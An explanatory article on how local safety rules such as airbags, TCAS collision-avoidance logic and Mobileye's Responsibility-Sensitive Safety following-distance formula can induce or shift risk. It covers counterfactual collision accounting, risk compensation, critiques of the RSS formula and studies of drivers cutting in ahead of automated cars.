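# How local safety rules can shift risk to places they do not cover

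## Local safety rules and the risk they can cause

A local safety rule is a constraint that engineers write by hand and that tests one quantity, moment or action rather than the whole outcome. For example, a car's frontal airbag inflates when sensors register a frontal crash above a set severity. NHTSA, the US regulator of vehicle safety, estimated in late 1996 that airbags had saved 1,664 people (1,500 drivers and 164 passengers). Its investigators had also identified 31 crashes in which the passenger-side bag killed a child. The severity test did not depend on who sat in front of the bag or how close they were, and a bag that inflated fast enough to protect an adult in a serious crash could kill a child in a minor one.

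Any rule of this kind has a check (what it measures), a threshold (the value that triggers it), and a fallback action (what the machine then does). The airbag measures crash severity and inflates when severity reaches a set level. A driverless car that must keep a safe distance measures the gap to the car ahead and brakes when the gap gets too short. When a software agent needs approval for each action, the approver refuses the next step if it looks dangerous.

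A fallback action, such as inflating an airbag, braking a car or putting an aircraft into a dive, has consequences of its own and is not necessarily a return to safety. The check that triggers the action may not measure those consequences at all.

### Four things that look alike

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a good example because aviation engineers have spent decades measuring both the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. US rules require it on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its logic as a large collection of if-then rules.

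TCAS extrapolates the paths of both aircraft at constant velocity. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below set thresholds, it alerts the pilots to the traffic or, if the threat is more serious, advises a manoeuvre. To choose the manoeuvre, it projects a climb and a descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and selects the direction that leaves more height between the aircraft. It then selects the gentlest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation (400 feet in an example from Katz and colleagues). If both aircraft carry TCAS, one unit selects first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", so that the aircraft don't both climb or both descend.

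Four different things can go wrong around such a system, and arguments about safety rules often run them together.

TCAS can fail to keep two aircraft safely apart even when it detects the other aircraft and advises a descent. This may happen because the other aircraft changes its rate of climb, which makes the projection of its path wrong.

Uncovered risk is harm that a rule doesn't check for and that would have happened without the rule too. For example, TCAS locates other aircraft through their transponders, so it can't detect the gliders and ultralights that carry none. A collision with one of them would be a reason to want better sensors, but it wouldn't be evidence that TCAS made anything worse.

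Induced risk is harm that happens only because the rule is in force. Suppose two aircraft would have passed 300 feet apart, but TCAS advises one pilot to descend and the other to climb. The second pilot ignores the advice and also descends, and the aircraft collide.

A rule can also just make a system less useful. As air traffic has grown, TCAS has issued more and more nuisance alerts, especially near busy airports, where some pilots are already keeping their distance by eye. An unnecessary alert takes up a pilot's attention and may cause a detour. Katz and colleagues warn that such alerts also distract pilots and erode their trust. These effects could eventually create danger, but evidence would be needed to show that they had.

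Of these four, only induced risk shows that a rule has moved danger from one place to another. Risk displacement is a fall in the harm a rule covers, together with induced risk elsewhere. If the new harm falls on different people, the displacement is also a risk transfer. Passenger-side airbags are a clear example. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Wiener (1998) cites federal figures, slightly later than those above, showing that these airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19, all of them drivers.

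Better coverage fixes the risk a rule leaves uncovered, but extending a rule that induces harm may induce more of it. Wiener, a legal scholar, points out that a weaker airbag would kill fewer children but also save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could make both groups safer. He also says that risk regulation has almost surely done more good than harm overall, and that some of the alleged trade-offs are exaggerated.

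### Counting resolved, unresolved and induced collisions

An evaluator has to know what would have happened without TCAS to tell whether TCAS induced a collision or failed to prevent one. Chludzinski (1999), in a report on simulation tests at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, calls the encounter without TCAS the "planned encounter". The evaluator simulates the same encounter with and without TCAS and checks each run for a near mid-air collision, which in Chludzinski's tests meant a vertical separation of 100 feet or less at the closest point. A near-collision is unresolved if it occurs in both runs, resolved if it occurs only without TCAS, and induced if it occurs only with TCAS.

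In an invented example with 10,000 encounters, counting only actual collisions, 100 encounters end in collision without the system. With it, 12 of those collisions still happen and 5 new ones occur.

| | Collision without the system | No collision without the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Collision with the system** | 12 (unresolved) | 5 (induced) |
| **No collision with the system** | 88 (resolved) | 9,895 (unaffected) |

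The usual summary figure is the risk ratio, which is the chance of a collision per encounter with the system in use, divided by the chance without it. Here the ratio is 17/100, or 0.17, of which 0.12 comes from unresolved collisions and 0.05 from induced ones. The total alone does not show how much of the risk was induced, since a system that left 17 collisions unresolved and induced none would also score 0.17.

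An 83% cut in collisions is a very good result, and it would be unreasonable to refuse the system because of the 5 collisions it causes. But the people in those 5 encounters would have been safe without it, and they are different people from those in the 88 encounters it resolved. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the same point with two medical treatments that have identical average effects. With one treatment, nobody dies who would have recovered untreated. With the other, one patient in ten does, but the treatment makes up for this by saving more of the rest. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point to actions in general, which can be better on average and still leave a large share of individuals worse off if their effects vary enough between individuals.

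### What an evaluation of TCAS found

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) did this accounting for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*. They drew 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of American air traffic that Lincoln Laboratory had built from nine months of radar data. They then simulated each encounter with various combinations of equipment and pilot behaviour. Without TCAS, about 0.3% of encounters ended in a near mid-air collision.

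When both aircraft had TCAS version 7.1 and both pilots followed its advice, the risk ratio was 1.59%, made up of 1.28% unresolved risk and 0.31% induced risk. Over a million encounters, TCAS reduced the number of near-collisions from about 3,100 to about 50, including about 10 that it caused.

If one pilot ignores the advisory, the ratio rises to 9.61%, made up of 5.34% unresolved risk and 4.27% induced risk. Unresolved risk increases about fourfold and induced risk about fourteenfold, so TCAS causes more than two-fifths of the remaining near-collisions. This is because the safety of the manoeuvre it advises to one pilot depends partly on the other pilot flying the matching one. Even so, the pair is far safer than it would be without TCAS.

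The risk ratio was 12.29% against an aircraft with a transponder but no TCAS. Katz and colleagues report similar results, with TCAS cutting the risk about 8-fold when one aircraft carries it and about 62-fold when both carry it and both pilots respond.

Pilots sometimes ignore advisories. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic control instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. Espindle and colleagues cite as a likely factor a weakness in the older logic, which failed to reverse its first advice when the situation got worse. They describe induced collisions with an unresponsive aircraft as typical of that weakness. Version 7.1 changed the reversal logic, and in their simulations the induced part of the ratio fell slightly, from 4.49% to 4.27%.

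An earlier study of nearly the same software, using a model of European traffic, put the risk ratio with one unresponsive pilot at 20.2%, about twice the American figure. Espindle and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the European aircraft, which climbed and descended more during encounters and were harder for TCAS to track. A risk ratio therefore depends on the environment as well as the rule. It also leaves out risks the rule does not cover. The American model includes only one-on-one encounters that TCAS should be able to resolve, so it excludes encounters with gliders that have no transponder.

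Version 7.1 of TCAS raised a real worry that it would shift risk to a third aircraft. It replaced the spoken advisory "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" with "Level Off, Level Off", because pilots who heard the old wording had surprisingly often changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. But near a busy airport, a pilot who levels off to avoid one aircraft might come into conflict with another. Espindle and colleagues used radar around Boston to collect 518 real encounters that involved the old advisory, and recreated about a quarter of the recorded sequences, including the third aircraft. The change triggered no additional advisories against third aircraft, and separation from them generally grew, although nothing in the logic explains why. This is decent evidence that the new advisory didn't shift risk to third aircraft, but it comes from one city and compares the new version with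 the old one, not with having no TCAS.

### When people adapt to the rule

In all of these cases the harm comes from the fallback action, but a safety measure can also shift risk without being triggered, if people take more chances because they know it is there. Economists call this risk compensation. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that the American car-safety standards of the 1960s had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by driving less carefully. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputes the claim, which it summarises as saying that more deaths outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it. If so, the standards transferred risk from car occupants to other people across the country.

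Later work has mostly found a smaller effect, or none. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation but concluded that the engineering benefits far outweighed it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for it. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated that study and extended its data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles, and the main estimates showed no rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Some of the estimates that weight states by population do show a rise, so the question is not fully settled. The answer may also depend on the device. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that drivers'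 riskier behaviour appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. In an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his original study "a primitive piece of work" and says that the current dispute is over how large the response is in specific cases.

### Compared with what?

To call a harm induced, researchers must compare what happened with what would have happened without the rule, and they can observe both only in a simulator. Engineers can simulate the same aircraft encounter with and without a rule, but road-safety researchers can't observe the same real drive with and without an airbag. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) criticize much of their field for relying on police reports, which omit crashes that a device or a more careful driver avoided.

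Even a clean experiment could not establish exactly how many collisions the system induces. Suppose the earlier example were run as two separate groups of 10,000 encounters, with 17 collisions in the group that had the system and 100 in the group that did not. The net benefit would be clear, but the number of induced collisions could be anything from 0 to 17, because no encounter appears in both groups. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) raises this objection, noting that strong conclusions about individual harm often need assumptions that no data could test, even in principle. It also uses an example from tuberculosis treatment to show that comparing treatments two at a time by counterfactual harm can produce a cycle, in which the second treatment beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

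Measuring every option against one fixed baseline avoids that circle, but someone still has to choose and defend the baseline, and "no rule at all" is not always the right choice. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023) used a pair of human pilots looking out for each other as the baseline for a standard for drones that must avoid other aircraft. The researchers had no suitable model of how pilots decide on a manoeuvre, so they used a freely available avoidance algorithm, which probably made the simulated pilots better than real ones. They accepted that bias because it would make the standard too strict rather than too lax. In Wiener's example of toxic waste clean-up, the risk added for workers is only the amount by which the job's risk exceeds that of the work they would otherwise have been doing.

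Four questions apply to any local safety rule: what it checks, what happens when it is triggered, where harm remains and where new harm appears, and what baseline the results are compared with.

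## The safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for driverless cars that three engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed in 2017. One rule requires the car to keep a safe gap to the car ahead. An exact formula sets the gap below which the car must brake, so we can work out what the rule covers.

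### Why Mobileye wanted a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that test driving can't show that a driverless car is safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. They thought society would expect machines to do a thousand times better, based on aviation standards and the fatality rate of airbags. A company would then need about a billion hours of driving as evidence, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They think simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator may correctly reproduce people's reactions to one driving style and still be wrong about their reactions to a new one.

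Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that a car never cause a crash and that it be able to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this narrower goal because it is impossible to prove that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot escape if the cars beside it steer into it. They took the idea from the duty of care in tort law, under which drivers must take reasonable care and, on their reading, may also make reasonable assumptions about everyone else. RSS defines what is reasonable in numerical terms.

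Under the model's five rules, a car must not run into the car ahead, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way when someone else has taken it. It must also take care where something blocks the view, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Two cars are in a "dangerous situation" when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. For each such situation, the model defines a "proper response", usually some form of braking.

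### The formula, term by term

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case the formula covers, the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the engineers assume it can. The follower takes a moment to respond and may be speeding up in the meantime. It then brakes too, possibly less hard than the car ahead, and both cars stop.

Let v be the follower's speed and w the speed of the car ahead. The follower responds after r seconds, accelerates by at most a until then, and afterwards brakes by at least b. The car ahead brakes by at most B. The minimum gap d is

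d = v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative.

The first term is the distance the follower covers at its current speed before it responds, and the second is the extra distance from accelerating. By the time it responds, its speed has reached v + a·r. A car that brakes steadily from speed s at rate b stops after s/b seconds at an average speed of s/2, so it covers s²/(2b), which gives the third term. The last term is the distance the car ahead travels while stopping, which reduces the gap the follower needs.

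In this example, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and the car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s².

| | Own braking at least 4 m/s² | Own braking at least 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at current speed before responding | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
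| Own stopping distance from 31 m/s | 120.1 m | 80.1 m |
| Stopping distance of the car ahead | −56.3 m | −56.3 m |
| **Minimum gap** | **79.1 m** | **39.1 m** |

Mobileye compares the formula with the two-second rule that new drivers learn. At this speed, a car covers 79 m in 2.6 seconds and 39 m in 1.3 seconds.

The columns differ only in the assumption about the following car's brakes. If an engineer assumes 6 m/s² and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car follows 40 m closer than it should. In the worst case, it hits the car ahead, which has just stopped, at about 18 m/s (64 km/h).

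*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) treats b as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so on a dry road the car can brake harder than b if necessary. On ice, 4 m/s² may be more than the tyres can manage.

The choice of B trades safety against usefulness. Raising it from 8 to 10 m/s² adds 11 m to the gap. If B were infinite, the last term would vanish and the gap would be 135 m, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally with such gaps, and they want regulators to set the values. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, likewise argues that a car that had to guarantee it would never hit the one ahead would always need the gap that is safe behind a race car.

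### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem for a single lane has several conditions:

- The gap is safe to begin with.
- The car ahead never brakes harder than B and never rolls backwards.
- The follower responds within r seconds, accelerates by no more than a until then, and brakes by at least b afterwards.
- The follower's assumed braking b is weaker than B.
- The car's measurements of distance and speed are correct.

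If all of these hold, the follower never runs into the car ahead.

The proof starts with a single episode of braking. The car ahead brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, it is the slower car from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If the follower starts out slower, the gap grows before it shrinks. In either case, the gap is smallest at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero at both points.

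The second step links the episodes. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the follower brakes until it has stopped or the gap is safe again, and a stopped car may not set off while the gap is too short. Because no collision happens within any episode, the cars never collide. Hasuo considers this valuable because it turns a question about the future into a condition that a computer can check now.

When several cars are nearby, the software works out the proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because the limits don't conflict. If the rules also told a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The single-lane theorem therefore gives no protection from the car behind, and it doesn't cover a car that cuts in too close.

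Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove a much broader theorem, which they call "utopia": if all road users follow all the rules, no collisions happen, even where buildings or other vehicles block the view. Hasuo considers a world without accidents unrealistic because human drivers may not comply. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) relays a similar criticism from work published in 2020, that the model's assumptions about other road users may be too simple for mixed traffic.

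Mobileye's engineers accept that the proof covers only driving decisions. In *Vision Zero*, which extends RSS to cars with human drivers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) list hardware failures, sensing errors and software bugs as remaining causes of crashes. They estimate that universal use of RSS would still eliminate at least 99% of accidents. That figure depends on their assumption that such failures would occur in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations, and they offer no crash data for it.

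Engineers must also write and prove a rule for each driving scenario, and Hasuo notes that the number of scenarios is huge. He suggests using RSS to supervise a more complex driving system, which would hand over control when it was about to break a rule. In scenarios without a rule, the complex system would drive as well as it could.

### Where real roads depart from the formula

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) checked the formula against ordinary mechanics. They were not fully independent, since Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, employed Weast and supported the research. Even so, they found a type of collision that the formula misses and concluded that safety cannot be guaranteed in some situations.

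The formula compares only the points where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens while they are still braking. If the follower has much better brakes than the car ahead, its calculated stopping point can be safely behind the other car's, even though the two would have collided before reaching those points.

For example, suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². The response time and acceleration are as before. The original formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. But the follower closes 3.25 m before it starts to brake, and by then it is 8 m/s faster than the car ahead. It closes another 8 m before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of 11.25 m.

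The corrected formula of Koopman and colleagues adds the distance closed during the response time, (v − w)·r + ½(a + B)·r², to the distance closed afterwards, which is the square of the remaining speed difference divided by 2(b − B). It uses this total if it is larger than the original result. The correction applies only when the follower is faster at the end of the response time and also has the better brakes.

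This doesn't refute the original theorem, whose proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the car ahead. Hasuo calls that condition crucial, but it is easy to leave out when implementing the formula in software. The problem doesn't arise if the engineer assumes strong brakes for every car ahead, but it can if the software estimates each vehicle's brakes in order to follow a slow-braking lorry more closely.

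The other findings concern the formula's inputs. Braking depends on friction between tyre and road, and the friction coefficient can exceed 1 with some materials, so no limit on B can be strictly proved without restricting which tyres people fit. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. A 10% gradient reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which increases the gap in the earlier example from 79 m to about 111 m. In a bend, the tyres must also provide the sideways force that turns the car, so tyres capable of 5 m/s² in total can brake at only 4 m/s² in a bend that uses 3 m/s².

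Conditions can also differ between the two cars or change while they are braking. The car ahead might brake on a cleared track through snow while the follower's tyres, slightly to one side, are on ice. The follower's brakes may be hot, or wet from a puddle. The car ahead may have upgraded brakes, or it may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes would allow. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley in which the car ahead slides down one side, up the other and then backwards into a follower that had left a large gap.

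Most of this is uncovered risk, since the rule did not cause the ice and a human driver would also have trouble in the icy valley. Assuming the worst conditions everywhere would address it, but cars would have to keep very long gaps. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a gap of about 40 m when the follower can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the car ahead at no more than 1 g. With the follower on ice, the gap rises to about 695 m. Across all the combinations of braking ability they consider, it ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m.

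One proposal is to divide the conditions in which a car may operate into many small domains, such as flat dry pavement or steep icy hills. Engineers would prove that a following gap is safe in the worst case within each domain, and the car would switch between domains as conditions changed. A car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather would switch before it detected any ice. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would slow right down, because a child may be running after it.

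Koopman and colleagues concede that this might look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but they think it makes the uncertainty more manageable, with a proof inside each domain and a probability that the car has chosen the right one. That seems fair, but the proof is only useful if the car has chosen the right domain, and it helps little if the road turns to ice after braking has begun. They left the mathematics of switching between domains to future work.

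### Crashes that are someone else's fault

One can also accept the mathematics of RSS but object to its goal. Under RSS, road users are responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response. A guarantee that the car will not cause crashes therefore does not cover crashes for which someone else is responsible.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who faces a red light at a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will wait. If the pedestrian steps out while there is still room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits them, the car is not responsible.

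In another example, nobody in the collision is clearly responsible. A car follows another at a safe distance. The car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the follower, which can't swerve because another car is alongside, hits the stationary vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. The car that swerved broke the rules, but it wasn't in the collision.

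Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* argues that robotaxi companies' safety figures should include crashes in which the robotaxi was not at fault. The paper does not name RSS, but its argument applies to any definition of safety that depends on fault. A car that is never to blame but keeps getting hit is less safe than one that also avoids getting hit. Companies that report only at-fault crashes have less reason to prevent the others. Fault can also be shared. In one crash, a robotaxi turned left in front of an oncoming car that was speeding, and one person in each vehicle was injured. The robotaxi company put most of the fault on the other driver.

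He also imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect, so they keep rear-ending it. It might have twice the crash rate of a human driver without ever being at fault. That would be induced risk, and a count of the robotaxi's at-fault crashes would miss all of it.

Koopman also sets out the opposing arguments, that it seems unfair to penalise a company for a crash it didn't cause, and that at-fault figures show how much of the danger comes from human drivers while they are still the majority. He would publish both figures. Comparing them would help show whether robotaxis had made the roads safer or only shifted blame to other people.

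Mobileye had replied to criticism of this kind within months of proposing RSS. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017), the company's chief executive, says people are mistaken to think RSS exists to protect manufacturers from liability. He says human judgment includes avoiding accidents as well as blame. A car with a green light may not drive into a vehicle blocking the junction, and under RSS it would be at fault if it did. A car may also break traffic law to escape a collision, such as by crossing a solid line. Weast adds that the duty to avoid crashes also applies when others break the model's assumptions, as when the car ahead brakes harder than expected.

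Formally, this duty requires the car to make an evasive manoeuvre when another road user has failed to make the proper response and the manoeuvre would prevent the collision if that road user carried on as before. The duty covers only manoeuvres that stay within set limits on acceleration and braking and respect the car's obligations to everyone else nearby.

RSS includes a safeguard against risk transfer, since a car may not avoid one crash by endangering a third party, even if the crash with the third party looks less serious. Shashua explains that software may misjudge severity, for example by missing a baby in the back seat of the other car. As a result, a car that follows RSS must not cause a minor crash even when that is the only way to avoid a terrible one, although a human driver might do so. Shashua says that Mobileye could change this rule if society wanted it to.

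Mobileye's reply deals well with the charge that RSS lets a car crash whenever it has the right of way, but not with crashes in which no permitted escape exists. The theorem doesn't show how many people those crashes would injure. Shashua challenges critics to find an accident in which RSS assigns blame differently from common sense. He says Mobileye found none in a federal study of 6 million American crashes, 99.4% of which fell into 37 scenarios. But this tests whether the model assigns blame sensibly, and a model could pass and still leave many people hurt. The suspicion about liability also has some basis, since Hasuo, who favours RSS, counts a clear limit on manufacturers' responsibility among its advantages.

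### Standards and products in 2025 and 2026

RSS has influenced standards, but the main international one, IEEE 2846, does not require it. IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, published the standard in 2022. It sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a safety model, such as how hard a car ahead may brake. IEEE (2021) reported that the working group had reviewed RSS alongside several other formal models. According to the group's web page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard excludes errors of perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

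The working group published a guide to applying the standard in April 2025 and an amendment covering more scenarios and road users in May 2026. Weast, of Intel, chaired the group until Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over in 2022 (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber but not Mobileye or Intel. An industry alliance in China has gone further, according to Mobileye, by using RSS as the basis for the definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response in its 2019 standard.

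Researchers still use RSS as a reference point. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic situations for testing, describes RSS as widely adopted and its distances as intentionally conservative. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) treats RSS thresholds as one of several ways to measure whether a car keeps enough space around it. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model to cars that run some of their driving functions on outside computers.

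Mobileye still listed RSS among its main technologies in December 2025. Volkswagen's driverless ID. Buzz uses a driving policy based on RSS, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA plans to run the vehicle as a robotaxi on Uber's platform in the United States, and Holon and Verne also use Mobileye's robotaxi technology (electrive, 2026, *Mobileye moves into robotaxi fleet management*). Mobileye has so far supplied technology to other companies' fleets, but it plans to launch its own robotaxi service in an American city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*).

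## How a guaranteed gap affects the traffic around the car

The single-lane theorem of RSS concerns only an automated car and the car ahead of it, but other drivers also respond to the gap between the two. A driver may move into the gap, and when the automated car brakes to restore it, the driver behind may hit the automated car.

### The cut-in hypothesis

Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, describe a common objection to cars that insist on a safe distance:

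1. An automated car leaves a safe gap, which is longer than the gaps between the human-driven cars around it.
2. Another driver moves into the space, and the gap to this new car is too short.
3. The automated car slows down until the gap is safe again.
4. A third driver moves into the restored gap, and the automated car has to slow down again.

A crash during one of the short gaps would be induced risk if a car that followed more closely would have left the other driver no room to cut in. Some people therefore recommend that automated cars deliberately follow at an unsafe distance. Counts of at-fault crashes could miss these crashes because under RSS the other driver is at fault for a reckless cut-in, as Hasuo notes.

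Some current software leaves very long gaps. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested how Autoware, an open-source driving system, follows another vehicle. Autoware passed with no collisions in 120 runs, but its median gap while cruising was 8.5 seconds.

### A test on recorded traffic

Althoff and Lösch tested the objection on vehicle movements that video cameras had recorded on two American roads in June 2005. One recording covers 2,442 vehicles in half an hour on about 500 m of Lankershim Boulevard, which has three junctions with traffic lights. The other covers 6,101 vehicles in 45 minutes on about 640 m of US Highway 101, a five-lane freeway.

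The study treated every vehicle as if it were automated and drove exactly as its human driver had, but responded to braking ahead in 0.3 seconds, compared with an assumed 2 seconds for human drivers. It then calculated the gap each vehicle needed in case the one ahead braked fully, assuming that all of them could brake at 8 m/s². If two cars have equal brakes and equal speeds, their braking distances cancel out, and the required gap is speed multiplied by response time. At 30 m/s, that is 60 m for a human driver and 9 m for an automated vehicle.

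| Share of gaps that were too short | Lankershim Boulevard | US Highway 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Following, human response time | 52% | 61% |
| Following, machine response time | 3% | 1% |
| Just before a merge, human | 24% | 29% |
| Just before a merge, machine | 1% | 0% |
| Just after a merge, human | 48% | 79% |
| Just after a merge, machine | 11% | 14% |

These percentages exclude gaps more than five times the safe distance. Response times of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds gave similar results for machines that were only following.

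Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars could fit into normal traffic and still keep a safe distance. They wouldn't need longer gaps than people already leave, so they would face no increased risk of cut-ins. Merges would still be dangerous, because on the freeway the share of gaps shorter than half the human safe distance rose from 14% in ordinary following to 42% just after a merge. But an automated car would be at risk after far fewer merges than a human driver, and Althoff and Lösch think it could reduce the risk further by slowing down as soon as it detected a merge.

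Following too closely on purpose also doesn't reliably keep other cars out. About a quarter of the drivers who changed lanes moved into a gap that, even before they merged, was too short for a human driver to be safe.

### Unequal brakes and faster traffic

The 9 m gap is for two cars that can brake equally hard. With the same response time and speed, the following car needs 28 m if it can count on braking at only 6 m/s², and 65 m if it can count on only 4 m/s². The earlier RSS example, which also allows for a slower response and some acceleration, required 79 m. Althoff and Lösch's recordings contain only gaps that human drivers chose, so they can't show how other drivers would react to a car that left much more room than everyone else.

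Le Vine, Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle automation and freeway ‘pipeline’ capacity*, varied the braking assumption using the same recording of US Highway 101, leaving out lorries and motorcycles. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and both cars braking at 8.6 m/s², human drivers' gaps were too short 1.5% of the time. When they assumed that the following car could brake at only 5.0 m/s², the figure rose to 12.5%. In those cases, an automated car that made this more cautious assumption would have needed a longer gap than the human driver left.

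This effect is smaller than the 79 m example might suggest because traffic in the recording averaged only 29 to 42 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a difference in brakes matters much less in slow traffic. Under the same RSS assumptions, the required gap falls from 79 m at 30 m/s to 14 m at 10 m/s.

Le Vine and colleagues also looked at the spaces that drivers had moved into, which averaged 33 to 46 m. At the same speeds, their automated cars would have left less than 15 m in every scenario except one that they considered implausible. They conclude that such cars do not appear vulnerable to the average cut-in at up to 40 km/h, but leave aggressive cut-ins to further research.

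There is decent evidence against the hypothesis for slow traffic, but neither study tests it at free-flowing motorway speeds, where a guaranteed gap may be several times longer. *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges* (Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work suggesting that adaptive cruise control may lead to more cut-ins if it stays 1.2 seconds or more behind the car ahead. The 79 m gap is 2.6 seconds long, more than twice that threshold.

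### Cut-ins ahead of real robotaxis

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured how closely human drivers cut in ahead of Waymo's automated cars and ahead of nearby human-driven cars. In about 26,000 nine-second recordings, it found 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 ahead of other cars.

When a vehicle cut in, the median gap was 7.6 m ahead of a Waymo and 9.6 m ahead of a human driver, and a similar difference remained between cars at similar speeds. But gaps under 5 m were less common ahead of a Waymo, at 9.1% of cut-ins against 14.4%. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo typically slowed by 2.4 km/h and the human driver by 1.4 km/h.

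Drivers seem to cut in somewhat closer to an automated car, which then slows down a little more. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit the car's caution and that others trust its brakes. As evidence of exploitation, they note that drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo were typically going about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo. But a faster car pulls away from the one behind, so their extra speed should make the short gap less dangerous.

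The paper also describes "more frequent cut-ins", which its data can't establish. Each recording has one Waymo but may have many human-driven cars, so the two totals are not rates per car. Nine seconds is also too short to show one cut-in leading to another, so the repeating cycle is still conjecture, although the closer cut-ins are a measured effect.

### Simulated merges

An automated car can also make a cut-in less dangerous by responding earlier. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues simulated human drivers merging onto a highway among automated cars. "Reactive" automated cars responded only when the merging car crossed the lane boundary. By then the gap may have halved, and the automated car may have to brake hard. "Predictive" cars responded as soon as the merging driver began the manoeuvre.

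The predictive cars did significantly better than the reactive ones. They stayed further from a crash, the crashes they risked were less severe, and fewer human drivers had to abandon a lane change. The risk around a reactive car peaked about halfway through the cut-in, while the risk around a predictive car stayed low throughout. The harm from reactive cars became prominent once they made up more than 10% of traffic.

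These results are based on estimates of how close simulated cars came to crashing, and the cars used a form of adaptive cruise control instead of RSS. Researchers have also simulated RSS itself. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) reviews a study by Gassmann and colleagues that calibrated RSS for cut-ins, but only at low speeds and without emergencies. It also reviews attempts to make RSS less cautious, including one for mixed traffic. How many cut-ins an RSS gap would attract at motorway speed is still unknown.

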